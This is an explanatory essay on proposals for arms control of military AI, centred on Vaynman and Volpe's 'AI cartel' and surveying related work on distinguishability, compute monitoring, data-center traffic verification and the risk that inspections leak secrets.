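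Military systems would also have to be more explainable than civilian ones. Many AI models reach their answers in ways that even their developers cannot follow. Under the cartel's rules, a weapon's AI would have to record its reasoning in a form people could check and include checkpoints for its most critical functions. Auditors would regularly confirm that all these features were present and working, and would monitor the places where members develop military AI.

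The cartel would require other countries to meet its standards before they receive military AI or security guarantees. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and require inspections from their customers. The group first aimed to ensure fair competition among exporters and took on nonproliferation later. It denied India sensitive technology until 2008, which shows that such a club can enforce its rules for decades but also make an exception for an important country.

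Vaynman and Volpe doubt that a single dominant power could make rules for military AI work by setting them alone. AI development is spread across many places and, in their view, lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or specialized factories. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that kept producing competitive models after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. They also think that two powers would be too few. The United States and the Soviet Union could shape the nuclear order together in the 1960s, but more governments have significant AI capabilities today, and private companies may matter as much as states.

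"Competition and Collusion" describes the rules as preliminary examples and leaves the details to a longer study, which does not appear to have come out by December 2026.

### Why companies might join

Companies build most advanced AI, so the cartel needs them to join. Vaynman and Volpe expect few to do so out of concern for global risks, but they give three commercial reasons to join, each with a precedent.

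Some customers pay more for wood that the Forest Stewardship Council has certified as coming from well-managed forests, and large retailers insist on it. Armed forces could similarly buy only AI that meets the cartel's standards.

Companies also join to avoid being shut out of a market. Vaynman and Volpe write that the US chemical industry could have lost $600 million a year if it had ended up outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, though they give no source for the figure. They argue that a company may prefer no rules but still want to join once governments have decided to make some.

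Finally, governments can make compliance cheaper. The Kimberley Process, which aims to keep diamonds that finance rebel movements off the market, relies on customs checks and border controls in 86 countries, which no diamond company could set up itself. For AI, governments might contribute detection tools and enforcement.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most relevant precedent because it covers weapons and allows inspections of private plants. But Vaynman and Volpe note in their 2023 article that the chemical industry pressed for limits on those inspections to protect its trade secrets. AI companies would probably do the same. They might accept a watermark on products they sell to armies, which costs them little, but oppose audits of the laboratories where they develop new models.

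### Hidden systems and intrusive audits

A watermark identifies the systems that a state has declared, but the danger in the dead zone comes from undeclared ones. An undeclared military system without a watermark looks just like a civilian system without one. To find it, inspectors would have to search civilian AI, which Vaynman and Volpe say governments will never allow. The collection's editors, in their introduction, praise the cartel for moving the problem "from the technically intractable to the politically challenging". That is fair for declared systems, but the technical problem of finding hidden ones remains.

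Vaynman and Volpe answer that early standards make later cheating harder. They note that Iran found it harder to hide its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a secret enrichment program needs buildings, centrifuges and uranium, any of which can reveal it, while someone removing a watermark from a model may need only a copy of the model and a computer. The rule on separate hardware is more promising, because a state that trained its military AI on special chips would have to retrain it, or at least adapt it, for ordinary ones.

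The audits are also subject to the disclosure constraint. Narrow audits may be tolerable, because an inspector can check a chip's markings without learning what the model on it does. But an inspector would have to read a weapon's reasoning to judge whether it is explainable, and a rival who knows how a weapon picks its targets can work out how to fool it.

On Vaynman and Volpe's own theory, the cartel could at best move military AI out of the dead zone and into the same category as warships. But a foreign intelligence service cannot read a watermark from a distance, the way it can recognize a warship from outside the shipyard.

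Vaynman and Volpe deal with cheating in a long note. They accept that competitive states will be tempted to break any agreement, and say that governance is possible only if a leader cannot keep a secret advantage for long and if cheating brings a limited advantage. For the AI cartel they make this more specific:

- The first state to reach AGI must not gain a massive advantage that would let it eliminate its adversaries.
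- A state must not gain large or lasting security benefits from blurring weapons that used to be easy to recognize.
- The rules must not reveal private corporate information that weakens a participant's strategic position or creates new vulnerabilities.

If these assumptions changed significantly, they write, the incentives to cheat could become too high for anyone to cooperate.

These conditions are demanding, and the last one nearly amounts to assuming that the disclosure constraint is gone. The condition on blurred weapons is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own warning that deception is advantageous in the dead zone. According to a War on the Rocks article on verification, a race for AGI that might produce a durable monopoly may offer little basis for restraint. It is also not enough for the conditions to be true. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that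 stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, and a watermark will not reassure a government that expects the winner to take everything.

### Rivals and chips in late 2026

One of the paper's factual assumptions is that the major powers will reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. More recent public test scores mostly support this. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary models, which companies keep on their own servers. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

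Other measures show a wider gap. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers don't have. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a better one.

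All these comparisons use models that the public can test, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This matters because Vaynman and Volpe's condition is about secret advantages. They expect commercial competition to keep breakthroughs visible, but a company can hold back its best model for months, and a government could use it in the meantime. Benchmark scores are not enough to determine whether three or nine months is too short to exploit such a lead, because that depends on what the model can do.

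The assumption that AI lacks choke points looks weaker. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centers. Their estimate was the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The 81,000 figure is roughly 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Huawei center will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

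Figures for chip production support the same conclusion as the single site, which could be misleading on its own. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and say that US export controls limit its ability to catch up. Huawei's production is constrained in particular by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

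AI thus does depend on specialized factories, and the United States has used that dependence to limit China's supply of chips. Chinese companies have still produced models within months of the best American ones, so Vaynman and Volpe's doubts about control by a single power still hold, though for a different reason than the one they give. US restrictions may also change. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a US government pulled between enforcing its chip controls and bargaining over them with China, and predicts a policy somewhere between the two.

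A choke point would help the cartel in part, by giving it leverage. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had leverage because its members controlled equipment that other countries wanted. If AI had no choke points, the threat of exclusion would carry little weight, and the cartel would struggle to impose its standards. Chips could provide that leverage, but most of it would belong to the United States and its allies. This makes China an awkward partner in a cartel of equals and gives Washington a reason to try setting the rules without a cartel.

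## How other writers on AI have used and disputed the argument

Coe and Vaynman's work entered the AI debate before Vaynman and Volpe's. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quoted it in an article on AI arms control to explain why states resist monitoring. Vaynman and Volpe's article, *Dual Use Deception*, came out the same year, and Stanford University's electrical engineering department hosted a talk on it on 6 June 2024. The talk gave engineers an early chance to hear the argument, though the department's notice did not mention AI.

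Four later texts discuss Vaynman and Volpe's work directly. Three apply it to new questions about AI, and the fourth is the editors' introduction to the 2025 RAND collection. The wider dispute over verifying limits on AI is also relevant to their claims, though it is not specifically about them.

### Distinguishability at each stage of development

Vaynman and Volpe score a technology as a whole, while Hickey (2024), then at OpenAI, examines separate stages in the life of a foundation model in *The GPT Dilemma*. Hickey treats these models as highly integrated throughout the economy but finds that their distinguishability, or how easily an outsider could tell military from civilian use, varies a good deal from stage to stage.

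| Stage | What an observer would examine | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low |
| Inputs | Data | Low |
| Inputs | Compute (chips and processing power) | Low to medium |
| Trained model | General abilities and specialist knowledge | Falls as the model improves |
| System | Software around the model | Medium |
| System | Military hardware | High |
| Deployment | Differences between military and civilian versions | Rises with specialization |

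Algorithms are the least promising input to monitor because a trained model is a fairly small file that someone can copy or move unnoticed. An observer can learn slightly more from data. Developers first train a model on a large, general set of text and images, then fine-tune it for a particular job on a smaller set, which may reveal what that job is. But they can also fine-tune a civilian model for military use at little cost. Compute is the most promising input, because only one company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and large training sites use a great deal of power.

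A system's military purpose shows in its hardware. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defense system built to stop short- and medium-range missiles. Hickey says Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in 2009 because it would be of little use against Russian missiles. A more general AI model could weaken this kind of reassurance, since software that predicts the path of one missile may learn to predict the paths of others, although the interceptors would still need changes.

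Hickey therefore prefers limits on weapons platforms to limits on models, which is close to the position Vaynman and Volpe took a year later. The precedent for limiting platforms is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, whose inspectors counted missiles and read serial numbers. Hickey doubts that inspectors could similarly confirm which model a weapon runs, because its owner can easily change the software, a weakness the cartel's watermarks share.

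Hickey also proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", under which states would test each other's models. A test can show what a model does without showing how its developers built it. But for military models, the test result itself may be what a state needs to keep secret. A government whose model can find mobile nuclear launchers, for example, would not want its rival to know.

The ratings are Hickey's judgments and do not rest on a set of cases. Some of the facts behind them are also out of date. In 2024 Hickey wrote that every company producing frontier models was American, and counted on those companies' usage policies to restrain military use. Chinese open-weight models are now months behind the frontier and, as Hickey warned, users can remove their safeguards.

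In a remark close to Volpe's early research, Hickey suggests that states might use the threat of developing their own foundation models as a bargaining chip, as Japan can with its nuclear capability. Hickey does not develop the idea. One difficulty with the comparison is that, while the United States has strong reasons to fear an ally's bomb, it is less clear what it would offer to stop an ally from building a language model.

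### A treaty on superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the same two scales. They agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they are more hopeful about arms control for artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks.

A project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centers, full of recognizable AI chips, so Katzke and Futerman expect that rivals could distinguish it from most civilian work. Superintelligence would also have low integration, because it doesn't exist yet and so can't be part of an economy. States could reduce the remaining risk by keeping the training sites separate from the computers that run their military AI. This would move superintelligence out of the dead zone and into the category with the best prospects for a treaty.

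Katzke and Futerman respond to people who want the United States to race for superintelligence because the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. The winner might also lose control of the system, or the few people who command it might be able to overpower a democratic government. Both states would then be better off if neither built it, and each would race only if it expected the other to.

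They illustrate this with a simple game. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table reverses this last pair, contradicting their text.) Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then yields 10p on average, and racing yields 2p + (1 − p). A state should hold back whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent, so on these numbers even mediocre verification would be enough.

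The argument depends on the numbers, however. If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, and no inspection system can change that. A government that expects to win safely will value racing this way.

The claim about distinguishability is also weaker than it looks. The largest AI data centers are commercial sites, and satellites that can locate them cannot show whether the next model trained there is a product or an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors who went inside to find out would be exposed to a company's most valuable work. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less compute.

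### Monitoring large training runs

Daley (2026) considers a more modest agreement in *Proving the Negative*. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let each other monitor it. Each could still train whatever it liked, and would gain only a warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expected a small lead to become permanent.

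This condition puts Daley at odds with Katzke and Futerman, who think a decisive prize makes cooperation more attractive because the race for it is so dangerous. Daley thinks such a prize gives the leader less reason to accept monitoring. The three disagree about what the leader expects to happen after it wins, which neither of Vaynman and Volpe's scales measures.

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, uses Vaynman and Volpe's scales to place frontier compute between missile silos and biotechnology. A training cluster has thousands of chips, heavy cooling and a large power supply, so a rival can find it. But the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

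To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, finding the site is fairly easy, but the disclosure constraint applies once monitors need to know what happens inside it.

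### Whether compute makes AI verifiable

Pessimists see little prospect of AI arms control. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes military and civilian AI as "identical technologies with different deployment contexts" and calls verification impossible. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to sign an agreement and break it, while American law would hold American companies to it. This second objection applies to almost any treaty with China, whatever technology it covers.

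Dodge and Hochberg list places where the United States could slow a rival's AI, among them lithography tools, advanced chip packaging and electricity. This list weakens their technical case, because equipment scarce enough to be a choke point is also easier to count than software.

Writers who are optimistic about verifying AI agreements start from the computing hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) compares an inventory of advanced chips to nuclear inspectors' uranium accounts. It concedes that nuclear inspectors have never had to judge source code or AI models, and that the cost of inspecting enough sites is unknown. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack nevertheless considers several approaches workable. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets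 of states or companies.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a system that depends heavily on those tools. States would declare their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training and usage data, and training code. Few governments or companies would show these to a rival, so someone has to check the declarations without revealing their contents to the rival.

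### A check on a data center's traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to start. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, fits this kind of check into a larger system. Together they would work roughly as follows:

1. Technicians place taps on every cable that carries information between a declared data center and the outside world.
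2. The taps turn the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Changing the data changes the code, but nobody can practically work back from the code to the data. The hashes commit the operator to a record without showing it to the auditor.
3. The operator declares what the data center was doing, such as answering customers' questions with a particular model.
4. Later, the auditor picks some of the hashes and demands the traffic behind them. The operator sends it to a secure facility and not to the auditor.
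5. The facility confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, which stops the operator from substituting an innocent record. It then reruns the work to see whether the declared job really produces that output.
6. The auditor receives an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand.

Each side would rerun the work on computers it trusts, and the two would compare results. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the only parts both sides must then trust are simple analog ones that both can inspect. This is an advantage between two governments that would each suspect the other's processors of hidden functions.

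The design addresses the disclosure constraint because, if it works as intended, the auditor learns little beyond whether the declaration was true. But it is still schematic, and until someone builds and attacks it, nobody can say how often it would catch a cheater or how much information it would leak. It also covers only declared data centers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues leave the search for undeclared computing to other methods, so their design does not address the hardest part of Vaynman and Volpe's detection constraint.

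Other checks also have gaps. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone cannot rule out hidden work at a declared site, though further checks can reduce how much could be hidden. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes chips that could prove a training run stayed under a limit without revealing the model or its data. The existing technology suits jobs on a single chip better than a full frontier training run.

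Secrets can also leak at the last step, when a person reviews the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers an automatic filter that flags forbidden uses of a model. Because the filter will make mistakes, someone has to check what it flags, and the paper acknowledges that this may be difficult to do without leaking sensitive information.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies rather than wait for better tools. They accept the disclosure that Vaynman and Volpe say no government will tolerate. Choussat and Khoja note that in July 2026 over a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for tools to pace AI development deliberately, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.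 This shows some demand for an agreement within the industry, but it doesn't show that a government would open its companies to a rival's auditors.

### Why better monitoring can mean better spying

Daley's main warning applies even to checks that reveal very little at a time. A series of bare compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can combine this information with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and scientific papers, and the AI that helps it catch violations will also help it draw these other conclusions. The rival can also store the data, so a state has to consider what its rival's future AI systems might find in it.

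A state that fears spying restricts what it shares, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which renews the fear of spying. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. No one could determine with instruments which number was right, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

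A rival can gather much of this information without any agreement, so monitoring does harm only through the extra information it reveals. On Coe and Vaynman's account, even that matters only if it improves the rival's prospects in a conflict by more than the agreement is worth. The pace of a laboratory's experiments, for example, may matter a great deal to a competing laboratory but have little military value. Designers can therefore measure and reduce the risk of Daley's loop, and Daley asks them to test in advance what each check reveals beyond compliance. Daley mentions recent work that reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but considers it unproven against a determined state.

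Even with perfect secrecy, the threshold would not stay meaningful. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model from a training run that stays under the limit. Some models also improve when they use more computation to answer, which involves no new training run to declare.

### Reactions to the cartel

The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues call the AI cartel "a powerful and novel strategy" and find the paper's account of companies' commercial motives compelling. They also suggest that a cartel could provide the baseline standards and incentives that Miles Brundage calls for in his chapter. Their praise is weaker evidence than an outside review would be, because they commissioned the paper. In their conclusion, they still treat the prospects for such cooperation as an open question.

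One of those editors, Michael Horowitz, had already argued with Lauren Kahn against applying nuclear models to AI. Their *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* appeared in AI Frontiers in June 2025, three months before the cartel paper. It does not discuss Vaynman and Volpe, but its argument bears on the cartel. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that it has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and that its military value grows gradually, whereas even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position.

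Horowitz and Kahn agree with Vaynman and Volpe that an "IAEA for AI" is a mistake, but their second reason also counts against the cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, and say that such cartels work only when members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Vaynman and Volpe themselves hold that AI has no such choke point, so the threat of exclusion from their cartel would have little force.

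Horowitz and Kahn doubt that chips can fill the gap. Smugglers have moved large numbers of them, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and more efficient models reduce the need for the best ones. Huawei's shortfall suggests that chips may give leverage for longer than Horowitz and Kahn imply, but their point about efficient models has held up well.

They would rather rely on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. The cartel would also set standards, and its appeal to companies that want to sell to armed forces does not depend on a scarce ingredient. Their objection is therefore weaker against the proposal to set standards than against the proposal to exclude other countries.

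The editors' introduction does not address the objection. No critique specifically of the AI cartel proposal appears to have been published by December 2026, so nobody who studies cartels, AI companies or Chinese policy seems to have challenged it in detail yet.
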